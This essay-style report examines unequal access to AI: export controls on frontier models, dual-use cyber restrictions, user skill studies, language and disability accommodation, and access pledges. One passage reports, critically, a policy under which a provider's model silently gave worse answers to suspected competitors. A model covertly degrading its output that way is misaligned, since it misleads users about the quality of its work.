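The June order was the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm warned that a company could break such an order even if no foreign employee opened a chatbot. If the company's sales software automatically sends requests to a restricted model, a colleague in another country might be using that model without knowing it.

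Chip rules apply at an earlier stage, by limiting which companies can train and run models. Chinese developers had used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

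Amodei supports export controls because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. But the chip rule could also affect people far from China. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this computing power entirely. A university in Nairobi that runs Moonshot's open-weight models would then wait longer for the next one.

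### The safety case for restriction

Suppose two people give an AI the code of a hospital's appointment system and ask it to list the security holes. One works for the hospital and wants to fix them, while the other wants to steal patient records. Their requests and the correct answers are identical, which is why Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use." A filter that checks only the request can't tell the two people apart, so the developer has to help both, refuse both, or find out who they are.

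Defenders also need more time than attackers. An attacker only has to find one flaw, but a defender has to find it, write a patch and get the patch onto every machine. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic thought the slow part was now checking, disclosing and fixing them. If the company had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, criminals could have searched the same code that day. Giving defenders early access can protect people who never use the model, since everyone who uses a patched browser is safer.

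Better safeguards would reduce the need for restriction but probably wouldn't remove it. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Restriction also lets a developer undo a mistake. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours of the order, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no commercial interest in the matter, wrote that limiting Mythos to security researchers "sounds necessary to me" (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, 2026).

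Vetting can't admit defenders without some risk of admitting attackers. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are criminals. A strict check that rejects 95% of the criminals and 10% of the honest applicants would admit five criminals and turn away 9,990 honest people. A looser check that rejects 80% of the criminals and 2% of the honest applicants would admit 7,992 more honest people and 15 more criminals. The looser check is probably better if the worst a criminal could do is steal one shop's customer list, but probably not if one of them could shut down a power grid.

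These arguments are strongest for a short time and for a few subjects. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, refusing an honest defender protects nobody. The arguments also don't justify withholding a whole general-purpose model if its dangerous parts can be separated. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The baker's grant application doesn't suffer if he is refused Mythos, but a volunteer who maintains software used by hospitals could lose a great deal.

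### The case against letting companies choose

Two months after Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic still had no formal programme for outsiders to apply for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent those months lobbying for it. A large security firm can send people to San Francisco to make its case, but a four-person start-up may not know whom to call.

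The October rules address much of the complaint about secret criteria, but the decision still rests with a company that has its own products to sell. Anthropic's Claude Security scans code for flaws and now runs on Mythos 5.2. A start-up that wants to sell a rival scanner built on Mythos needs Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal to anyone else. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer. They include an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a hospital's only IT worker would find hard to prove.

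Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to companies having this authority at all. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he discusses a policy that let Anthropic silently worsen answers for people who seemed to be using its model to train competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the real problem was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". In response to the safety argument, he says that if AI is that dangerous, more independent researchers should be looking for its faults. His argument is persuasive for research on how models behave, but less so for a tool that finds unpatched holes in hospital software.

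Giving the decision to a government wouldn't necessarily make it fairer. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, expects each new model to go first to US security agencies, then to trusted American firms and a few foreign ones, and much later to everyone else. In *Cut Off*, he warns that Washington could use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations. The June order, issued after he wrote, fits part of his forecast because it sorted users by nationality and American organisations got Mythos back first. But the restrictions on Fable lasted less than three weeks.

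### Middle courses and their costs

Staged release gives defenders access to a model before the public. Later users have to wait, and a firm in the first group may win customers from one in the second. A fixed date for general release would stop the first stage from becoming permanent, but it might come before the flaws are patched. A developer could instead open access once partners had fixed an agreed share of the serious flaws. The length of the wait would then depend on the patching it is meant to allow, but slow partners could delay access for everyone else.

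When a company publishes its eligibility rules, applicants know what to prepare and outsiders can notice when the company breaks them. But criminals also learn which documents to forge. Stricter evidence requirements keep out more impostors, but they also keep out honest newcomers. For example, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation must be at least a year old and employ two certified testers to get Anthropic's middle level of access. Checking applications also takes staff time, and reviews at that level currently take longer than the two-week target.

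An independent appeal would matter most to people whom a company rejects by mistake or for commercial reasons. The reviewer would need to see why the company refused, which may include how it detects attackers, so some of the hearing would have to be secret. Somebody would have to pay for the reviewer, and some appeals would give access to people who should not have it. Anthropic has said it wants a government that blocks its models to follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and applicants could reasonably ask Anthropic for the same.

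Researchers could get access without a general release. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's, which lets them examine models that the public can't use. The company gives up some secrecy, and the arrangement doesn't help scientists who want to use the models for their own work. Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which universities and other institutions would share top models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. He estimates the full cost of training one new frontier model at billions of dollars and accepts that a commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. Letting more researchers apply to use existing models would be far cheaper, but their access would depend on the companies whose models they might criticise.

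## Skill: why the same tool helps some users and not others

Two people with unlimited use of the same model at the same price can still get very different results. In Kenya, researchers gave hundreds of small businesses the same AI adviser, and it seems to have helped the stronger businesses and hurt the weaker ones. At a large software company, an AI assistant helped the least skilled customer-support workers most. Using AI well takes several skills, and the two tools required them to different degrees.

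### Four skills

To get something done with AI, a person has to see that AI suits the task, specify what they want, judge the output and act on it. The baker with the laptop did all four, while the baker with the phone saw that AI suited the task but struggled to specify his application and judge the output.

It can be hard to tell which tasks suit AI, because a model may do well at one task and badly at another that looks no harder. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks within the AI's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. But *Verified, not generated* (2026) notes that in the same experiment, on a task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the correct answer than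 those who didn't.

People can also miss tasks that AI would do well. Daepp and Slaughter's study of Bing Copilot users gives some idea of how narrowly people used AI once they had it. They sampled up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user from April to September 2024, excluding anyone with fewer than five conversations. A language model summarised each user's conversations, then used the summary to help sort each conversation into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care or leisure. Its labels matched one human reviewer's on 73.8% of a test set, while the two human reviewers' labels matched each other on 69.8%.

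Everyone in the sample had used the same free chatbot repeatedly, but what they used it for varied with their country's income. Schooling and paid work were more often the main use in poorer countries. Household tasks and personal care were the main uses for fewer than 10% of users, and were more common in richer countries. In Asia and Africa, people used English more than the estimated number of English speakers would suggest.

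Of the people who ever used the chatbot for schooling, 57.8% used it for schooling in most of their conversations. Some of them may not have realised that a chatbot could also explain an eviction notice. But the study doesn't measure skill, and Daepp and Slaughter suggest other explanations, such as people in richer countries paying for a different chatbot to use at work.

### What easier interfaces change

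Chatbots have made it much easier to specify a task, because people can describe what they want in ordinary language and correct it as they go. A good chatbot can also ask for missing information. If the second baker's chatbot had asked for the funder's criteria and his energy bills, he wouldn't have needed to know they mattered.

He would still have had to check the budget. An easier interface might make that harder, because a polished application with a wrong total looks more trustworthy than a page of generalities. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) similarly found that demonstrations and extra time helped data science students write clearer prompts, but the students still had trouble evaluating the answers. Those with more technical experience gave the AI clearer context and broke problems into parts, while novices tended to turn to it when they ran into difficulties.

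Agents can also take some of the actions themselves, such as filling in and submitting a form. They can't make Daniel's manager accept a new rota, because that depends on Daniel's position at work, which capability theorists call a conversion factor. An agent could also show people what AI can do by suggesting tasks unprompted, but they would have to judge which suggestions were worth accepting.

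### The Kenyan experiment

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment that tested whether AI advice could help small businesses make more money. The researchers recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements. The median participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Their businesses included food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés, and most made between $15 and $340 a month in profit.

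The researchers randomly selected 322 of them to get free, unlimited use of a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4 and was instructed to suit its advice to small Kenyan businesses. For example, it would suggest raising money through family, friends or an informal savings group, not venture capital. It usually answered a question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to hear more about one. The other 318 owners received a business training guide, which almost none mentioned when describing what they had changed.

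Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the owners four times about their revenue and profit. They found no clear average effect. But in the final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that had started in the weaker half did nearly 10% worse because of the AI. Those in the stronger half may have done more than 15% better, though the evidence for this gain is weaker because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

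The stronger owners didn't seem to be better at using a chatbot. Both groups sent a similar number of messages on similar topics and received similar advice. A program trained to predict from the messages whether an owner was strong or weak did no better than chance. Owners who had already used ChatGPT at least weekly, about a third of the sample, didn't benefit detectably more than the others.

Weaker and stronger owners followed different advice. Among weaker owners without AI, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing their recent changes. The share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with AI. Stronger owners more often made changes specific to their business. The researchers' article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a car-wash owner who introduced a popular detergent and began selling cold drinks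 to waiting customers, and an internet café owner who started renting out gaming accessories.

The researchers conclude that the stronger owners were better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose the AI gives an owner 24 suggestions, of which eight would each raise her profit by 5%, eight would change nothing and eight would each lower it by 5%. Adopting two good ones would raise her profit by about 10%, adopting two bad ones would lower it by about 10%, and choosing at random would leave it unchanged on average. Otis and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a similar mix of good and bad advice in their online appendix.

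Judgment may not be the whole explanation. A car-wash owner needs cash to stock drinks but not to cut prices, so some weaker owners may have recognised the better ideas but been unable to afford them. Advertising also costs money, though, which counts against this explanation. The analysis of what owners wrote was also exploratory, and owners reported their own profits.

### Customer support, where novices gained most

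In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found almost the opposite pattern among 5,172 customer-support workers at a business software company. The company introduced an AI tool to different workers at different times. The tool ran on a version of GPT-3, read each customer chat as it happened, and suggested replies that the worker could use, edit or ignore.

Workers with the AI tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced workers improved by about 30%. After two months in the job, workers with the tool did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

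The AI had learned from the company's successful workers, so a novice who followed its suggestions was often copying what an experienced colleague would have written. Experienced workers had less to learn from it, and could do worse by accepting a suggestion instead of writing their own reply.

### Why the results differ

A customer-support chat deals with a particular problem, and the worker can often tell within minutes whether a reply has solved it. Running a business is much more open-ended. If a shopkeeper cuts her prices, she may not know for months whether it was a mistake, and even if her profits fall, the cause could be a new competitor or a bad harvest.

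The customer-support tool also showed its suggestions during the chat, already written as replies, so workers didn't have to think of consulting an AI or explain the problem. When the system had too little data on a subject, it might not suggest anything. With the Kenyan adviser, the owner had to ask a question, then decide which of the several ideas it offered suited her business and how to carry it out.

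The company also supervised the work. It chose the tool, the task and the measure of success, whereas nobody was responsible for noticing when a Kenyan owner followed bad advice. *Verified, not generated* describes a general pattern in which, where AI widened gaps or did harm, the user rather than the organisation that provided the AI decided what to accept. But customer-support workers could also ignore suggestions. They probably needed less judgment because more of the suggestions were good.

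An experiment in Argentina helps separate these differences because it used a bounded task and involved no employer. Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults a business problem, presented as an email from their boss, and all the information they needed to reply. Some could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Without AI, people with more education outscored those with less by 0.548 standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller. AI may therefore be able to narrow a gap on a bounded task even when no company supervises the work.

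The pattern isn't completely consistent, though. Cruces and colleagues cite field experiments in which less experienced software developers gained more from AI, but also a study of over 160,000 developers in which the gains were concentrated among experienced ones.

The weaker users in customer support gained with a version of GPT-3, while the weaker Kenyan businesses lost money with the more capable GPT-4, so a better model doesn't explain the difference. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that the lowest-rated customer-service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, used an AI tool at a rate of 39.3%, compared with 18.3% for the highest-rated. The tool improved service on average, so heavy reliance by weaker workers isn't necessarily a problem if the advice is good enough.

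### Does training narrow the gap?

Many people have had no help learning to use AI. In the Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, 76.2% of people who didn't use generative AI had no training in it, compared with about half of users. In the United States, *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access to Training* (Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw, 2026) found that many workers considered AI training important, but a significant share of employers didn't yet provide the training or the tools. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that AI can reduce inequality in controlled studies partly because those studies even out who uses it. In ordinary workplaces, training and encouragement from managers seem to matter more.

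Training can raise everyone's performance without narrowing the gap between weaker and stronger users. If a course raises weaker users' scores from 40 to 50 and stronger users' from 70 to 80, the gap is still 30 points. A trial therefore has to report results for the two groups separately, and preferably test both groups on real work.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, came fairly close to such a test. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others used textbooks, videos and other resources without AI. Students with ChatGPT did better on average, but those who were less able to prompt the AI and check its answers gained little or did worse. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who gained.

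Some of the novices with ChatGPT also received a roadmap of which topics to study and in what order. This made their results less uneven. With the roadmap, students didn't have to work out what to ask about next, but they weren't taught how to work it out themselves. Anand and Idan recommend short courses in using AI, but they didn't test one in their experiment.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested training in which people played the role of a language model. Those who took part scored 55.22 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.44 for those who didn't. They scored higher on understanding and applying AI, but not significantly higher on recognising when AI was trying to persuade them or how it might influence them.

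Training can improve how people use AI, but these trials give little reason to think that a short course closes the gap in judgment. Even the Kenyan owners had a brief introduction before they started. David Holtz, one of the study's authors, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence human coaches can help when they supplement AI advice. The assistant cost only a few dollars per participant, so a coach would probably account for most of the cost.

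### Depending on AI

A person who works well with AI may not work as well without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 69 children and teenagers learned to program over ten sessions. During training, those with an AI coding tool did much better than those without one (by 1.67 standard deviations). But on a test without AI immediately afterwards, the two groups did about equally well.

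Adults at work have kept some of their gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the customer-support tool went down, workers still did better than they had before using it, especially if they had followed its advice closely. In Argentina, once Cruces and colleagues took AI away, people who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't. But the gap between education groups grew again, to 0.200 standard deviations among those who had used AI. Heavy AI users did well on the main task whether or not they put in much effort themselves, but those who had put in more effort did much better on the follow-up.

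Errors and outages also do more harm to people who have nobody else to ask. Suppose an AI advises the tailor and the architect from the section on cost about official letters. Its advice is right 90% of the time and saves them $30 each time it is, but they pay a $200 penalty when it is wrong. The tailor acts on every answer and gains an average of $7 per letter. The architect gains $25 because his accountant catches nine in ten of the mistakes. A single penalty equals the tailor's entire monthly income and 4% of the architect's.

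The tailor is still better off on average with AI than with no help, so telling her not to rely on it would be poor advice unless she had an alternative. A free telephone line to a human adviser would help her more, particularly with letters where a mistake is expensive. It would also give her someone to call if the AI stopped working on the day of a deadline, as the architect already has in his accountant.

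### Will better agents make skill irrelevant?

Perhaps users won't need these skills for long. Few people check a calculator's sums, and users may eventually trust an agent's budget in the same way. If the AI in the last example were wrong only 1% of the time, the tailor would gain $27.70 per letter and the architect $29.50. The accountant's checking would then be worth less than $2 a letter. The people in Argentina who did well with little effort also suggest that AI can make up for much of what a user lacks on a bounded task.

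Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives mixed evidence on how much skill matters. The company analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Knowing how to program made little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else, counting only successes with firm evidence, such as passing tests.

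Knowing the subject mattered more. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules her program had to enforce. People whom Anthropic rated as novices at their task succeeded in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those it rated intermediate or higher. Most of the benefit came from basic competence, and experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others.

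Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so the agents had taken over much of the technical work while leaving people to choose the goal and the approach. But Claude rated both the users' expertise and the success of the sessions. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice.

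A better test would be to repeat the Kenyan experiment with a current agent that could read each business's sales records, reject generic advice and check whether its suggestions were working. If the weaker businesses' profits then rose as much as the stronger ones', the owner's judgment would matter much less than it did in 2023. Researchers could also give successive models to similar groups of novices and experts and see whether the gap between their results disappears. The participants would need to choose their own tasks, because a researcher who assigns a well-defined problem has already decided that it suits AI and done much of the work of specifying it.

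## Accommodation: language, disability, devices and working conditions

Accommodation means changing a service to suit people's language, disability, phone or working day, rather than training people to suit the service. The provider could give the baker with the phone a model that works well in his language and show him the budget in a form he can read on a small screen. Without those changes, he is left with extra work, such as learning better English or borrowing a laptop.

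### Why language affects quality and price

Models learn a language mainly from text, and they have far more text in English than in most other languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that models generally did better in African languages with more data and worst in those with very little, such as Wolof.

The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Tokens are the pieces that a program called a tokenizer splits text into before a model reads it. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which developers build from sequences of characters that often occur together in sample text, and that text is mostly English. A common English word may therefore be a single token, while the tokenizer may split a word in Odia, an Indian language, into many. As a result, Odia speakers can pay more for the same request, wait longer for the answer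 and fit less text into one conversation.

Researchers first measured differences in token counts between languages in 2023, according to *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026). Petrov and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same text, and Ahia and colleagues linked the difference to higher costs. Newer tokenizers have reduced the penalty for many languages, but not all. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences for *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*. The table shows how many tokens each language needed for every English token.

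| Language | GPT-4's tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer, which GPT-5 also uses | Tokenizer of Sarvam 105B, an Indian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a token allowance that covers 100 letters in English would cover about 64 in Hindi and 20 in Odia. People with unlimited free chat don't pay more because of this, but developers who build services for them do. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-support chatbot on GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees a month in English and 283,601 in Odia. On Sarvam 105B, the Odia version would cost about 5,100 rupees, mainly because Sarvam charges much less per token. Arimbur and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the two models' answers.

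Hindi speakers using GPT-4 could avoid much of the token penalty on their language by writing it in Latin letters, which took 60% fewer tokens than Devanagari. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Latin letters take 8% more tokens than Devanagari, so Hindi speakers no longer have this reason to give up their script.

A better tokenizer wouldn't necessarily improve the answers. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found no significant link between the token penalty and GPT-4o's accuracy across 15 African languages. The model averaged only 37% on three tests in Wolof, which had one of the smaller penalties, but 59% in Amharic, which had by far the largest. *The Token Tax* (2025) did find lower accuracy in languages that needed more tokens per word, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of its tests.

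### How well current models work in other languages

The best models now answer knowledge questions almost equally well in many languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each model's score as a percentage of its English score. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 99.4% in Hindi and 98.5% in Yoruba, while the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 gets 96.6% in Hindi and 87.0% in Yoruba. Yoruba speakers who can't afford the best model therefore lose more accuracy than English speakers who can't afford it.

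Translation quality still varies across languages, even with strong models. On the harder part of *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.92 for Maltese but 0.62 for Fijian. Its Fijian score was still well above Claude Opus 4.6's 0.41.

The gap between English and other languages is larger for agents than in Anthropic's knowledge test. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated simulated tasks involving email, calendars and other apps into ten languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Japanese, and gave each agent three attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages. Across seven models, the gap ranged from 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. With only one attempt, Claude's gap grew from 9.1 points to 14, which matters to a user whose agent can submit a form only once.

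Part of the gap came from the test itself. In one task, the translation turned the "titles" of calendar events into job titles. Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 55% of Claude's gap to the agent, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to the automatic grader. Some of the agents' errors came from grammar. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian often don't mark whether a noun is singular or plural, so agents sometimes did more than the user had asked. An agent told to cancel a meeting might cancel several.

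All ten languages have many speakers and plenty of text, so the test doesn't show how well agents would do in Odia or Wolof. Newer agents may do better, but increasing model size alone may not close the gap. In one family of Qwen models, the gap was wider for the largest model than for the smallest.

### Did better Japanese bring in more users?

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) links rising AI use in Asia to better model performance in Asian languages. On one knowledge test, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80% with GPT-4o, and the gap with English shrank from 20 percentage points to 9. In the first quarter of 2026, the share of working-age people in Japan who used AI rose by 3.4 points, compared with 1.5 points worldwide.

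It is plausible that people use a service more once it works well in their language, but these figures don't establish that better Japanese caused the rise. Models also became better at other things, and Microsoft mentions new national policies in Japan. Its figures also show use rising by 3.3 points in the United Kingdom and 3.8 in Ireland, where most people could already use AI in their first language. Japan started from a lower base, so its rise was proportionally larger. A better test would be to improve a service in one language at a time and compare that language's speakers with similar people still waiting for improvements in theirs.

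### When AI helps disabled people, and when it shuts them out

For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision Americans who use screen readers, programs that read the screen aloud. AI helped them read documents, describe images and identify objects, so they could ask family and friends for help less often. But these benefits depend on being able to operate the interface, and some interfaces had unlabelled prompt fields or unclear buttons. One person could hear an answer but couldn't find it on the page to copy it.

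The interviewees also often could not check what the AI told them. They were happy to have it draft emails but preferred a person for medical or financial information. If AI misreads the dose on a medicine bottle, it can sound just as confident as when it is right. Dey and colleagues chose people partly for how often they used AI, so the study probably missed many who had given up on it.

Developers can fix many of these interface problems with ordinary web design. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) quotes a user who couldn't tell when a coding tool had finished its answer. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a chat page, developed with a blind co-author, that announces "AI is thinking", reads out new answers and identifies each speaker.

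AI-generated material can also be inaccessible. For *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials*, Amado-Salvatierra (2026) asked a model to make teaching materials and scored them against criteria based on the main international web accessibility guidelines. The average score was 24.2% after ordinary requests and 96.7% after requests that spelled out the criteria. The trial was small, with one model and one scorer, but the difference is very large. Providers could apply the guidelines by default, which would help teachers who don't know to ask for them.

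There is less evidence about people with speech or cognitive disabilities. A dyslexic sales lead told Abdulhamid and colleagues about using AI for most emails, then editing them to "sound like me". Someone who stammers needs a voice service that waits for them to finish, and someone with memory problems may need short steps and a record of their earlier decisions. An AI agent could keep track of the steps, but approving a long plan from it might be harder than doing the task.

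The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries that have joined it to work towards equal access to information technology, including services that private companies offer to the public. It also treats the denial of "reasonable accommodation" as discrimination. A reasonable accommodation is a change that a particular person needs and that doesn't impose a disproportionate or undue burden. The convention binds governments, so people usually need national laws to enforce these rights against a company.

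The European Accessibility Act, which has applied through the national laws of EU countries since June 2025, requires companies to ensure that disabled people can perceive, operate and understand certain products and services. These include computers, smartphones, consumer banking and online shopping. Very small service companies are exempt, and others can argue that compliance would be a disproportionate burden. The act doesn't list AI chatbots as a separate category. It covers a bank's chatbot if customers use it for banking, but it is less clear how far it covers a general-purpose chatbot beyond the page that sells subscriptions.

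### Apps, text messages, calls and offline models

Many people have a phone but can't run an AI app. Agbeyangi and Lukose report that Kenya has more phone connections than people, yet only 48% of the population is online. In rural Africa, most phones have only basic functions. Their owners could still reach AI by text message or voice call, without paying for data.

| Channel | What it requires | What the user loses |
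|---|---|---|
| App or website | A smartphone or computer, and data | Little, until the connection fails |
| Text message | Any mobile phone and a signal | Photos, files, long documents and readable tables |
| Voice call | Any phone and a signal | A written record, and an easy way to check figures |
| Offline model | A fairly powerful phone or laptop, and one large download | Current information, the strongest models and agents that work online |

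A standard text message holds 160 characters in the basic Latin alphabet but only 70 in scripts such as Devanagari, which Hindi uses. A longer message is split into parts, and each part holds slightly fewer characters because it must also carry the data the phone uses to rejoin them. A 1,000-character answer therefore takes seven messages in English and fifteen in Hindi.

Text messages don't have to limit what the AI can do, because an agent could run on the provider's computers. It could prepare the baker's whole grant application and text him when it had finished. But he couldn't easily check the budget on a basic phone before the agent submitted it. The provider could text him a summary and let him collect a printed copy from a library.

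Voice calls suit people who have trouble reading, if the AI understands their accent. Offline models work without a signal, but they can add to the extra tokens that some languages need compared with English. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer but 4.5 times as many with Qwen2.5's, which is an open-weight model's tokenizer. On a slow laptop, those extra tokens would make the user wait longer.

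### What workers need before they can use an answer

Abdulhamid and colleagues studied Kenyan and Nigerian businesses in 2023 and found that writing a draft with AI was seldom the hard part. Workers also had to make the draft safe to send to a client, which the researchers call "release work". This includes checking claims and sources and deciding what to leave to a person. One manager let AI analyse financial information but did not let it make any financial decisions.

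Drafts also had to fit local circumstances. A partner at a Kenyan law firm complained that "Americanised" answers missed a scanned court case affecting how a statute should be read. A colleague asked for the creation story of Kenya's Meru people and got several different versions. The founder of a technology company tried to clone their own voice, but the result sounded British or American. Some workers stopped mixing languages or switched to English so the tools would understand them.

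A current model might well find the scanned case, but the lawyer would still be responsible for the advice. Providers can reduce the work a lawyer does before releasing advice by giving each claim a working link to its source and by saying which country's law an answer relies on. The study probably understates the language problems, because all its interviews were in English.

Privacy concerns limited what people could ask. One sales lead used ChatGPT to draft emails but refused to give it monthly sales figures, so it couldn't help analyse them. An employer could solve this with a business account that protects client data and a clear rule about what staff may enter. Twelve of the 27 people interviewed owned or had founded their business, and many of them could probably set such rules themselves. An employee like Daniel has to ask his manager, and professional secrecy or local data protection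 law may forbid it even if his manager agrees.

A worker with only short breaks needs a service that saves unfinished work and doesn't make them explain everything again. Some problems still need a person. *Designing AI for Real Users* (2026), which covers shops' AI systems, recommends a clearly labelled way to reach one. Otherwise, a customer who can't use the chatbot may be unable to get a refund. Staff cost more than software, so a provider might reserve them for urgent or expensive problems and for people the AI has already failed to help.

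### Testing one task under different circumstances

A provider can find many of these problems by giving different people the same task. Suppose the task is to dispute an electricity bill that contains a known mistake. Before the test, the researchers decide that a successful complaint must identify the mistake, ask for the right refund and reach the right office. They start with fluent English speakers who have a laptop, a good connection and an uninterrupted hour, then change one circumstance at a time.

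| Circumstance | What the researchers change | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The bill and the conversation are in Odia, and a native speaker checks the translation beforehand | Mistakes that don't occur in English, and extra tokens |
| Disability | Regular screen reader users do the task with their own equipment | Steps they can't finish without sighted help |
| Device | Testers have only text messages or a voice call | Whether they can check the complaint before sending it |
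| Connection | The signal drops for five minutes halfway through | Lost work or duplicate complaints |
| Time | Testers get three 20-minute breaks on different days | How much they have to repeat |
| Privacy | Testers may not enter a name or account number | Whether the AI can still help |
| Local rules | The bill comes from Kenya | Whether the complaint follows Kenyan rules |

Several testers with similar experience of AI should try each version repeatedly, because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. Reviewers who don't know the testers' circumstances should judge the complaints. The researchers should also record the time, the cost and any help from other people.

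Testers should first use the default settings, then try again with the best available settings and instructions. If they succeed only on the second try, the provider already has a solution but leaves users to find it. The researchers should also test circumstances in combination. The second baker might manage in his own language on a laptop, or in English on his phone, but still fail in his own language on his phone.

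## Universal access pledges, national programmes and proposed guarantees

In 2026 OpenAI and Meta each promised advanced AI to everyone, and South Korea's government set out to give its whole population a free AI service. How far people can rely on such a promise depends on what it covers, how good the service has to be, when it starts and whether anyone can enforce it.

### What OpenAI and Meta have promised

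In April, OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Our principles* that the company wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" (Altman, 2026). In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) listed a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth among OpenAI's three main goals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, went further in August. In the company's *The Future is for Everyone*, he promised everyone access to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability.

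| | OpenAI's principles (April) | OpenAI's plan (June) | Meta's essay (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Easy-to-use AI with "a lot of compute power" | A personal AGI | A personal agent that works around the clock |
| To whom | "Everyone", or as many people as possible | Everyone on Earth | Everyone, with free versions for billions |
| Quality | Users can reliably do "increasingly valuable tasks" | Useful and easy enough for every person to benefit | "Exceptionally capable", with no standard for the free version |
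| By when | No date | No date | No date |
| Who can enforce it | Nobody outside OpenAI | Nobody outside OpenAI | Nobody outside Meta |

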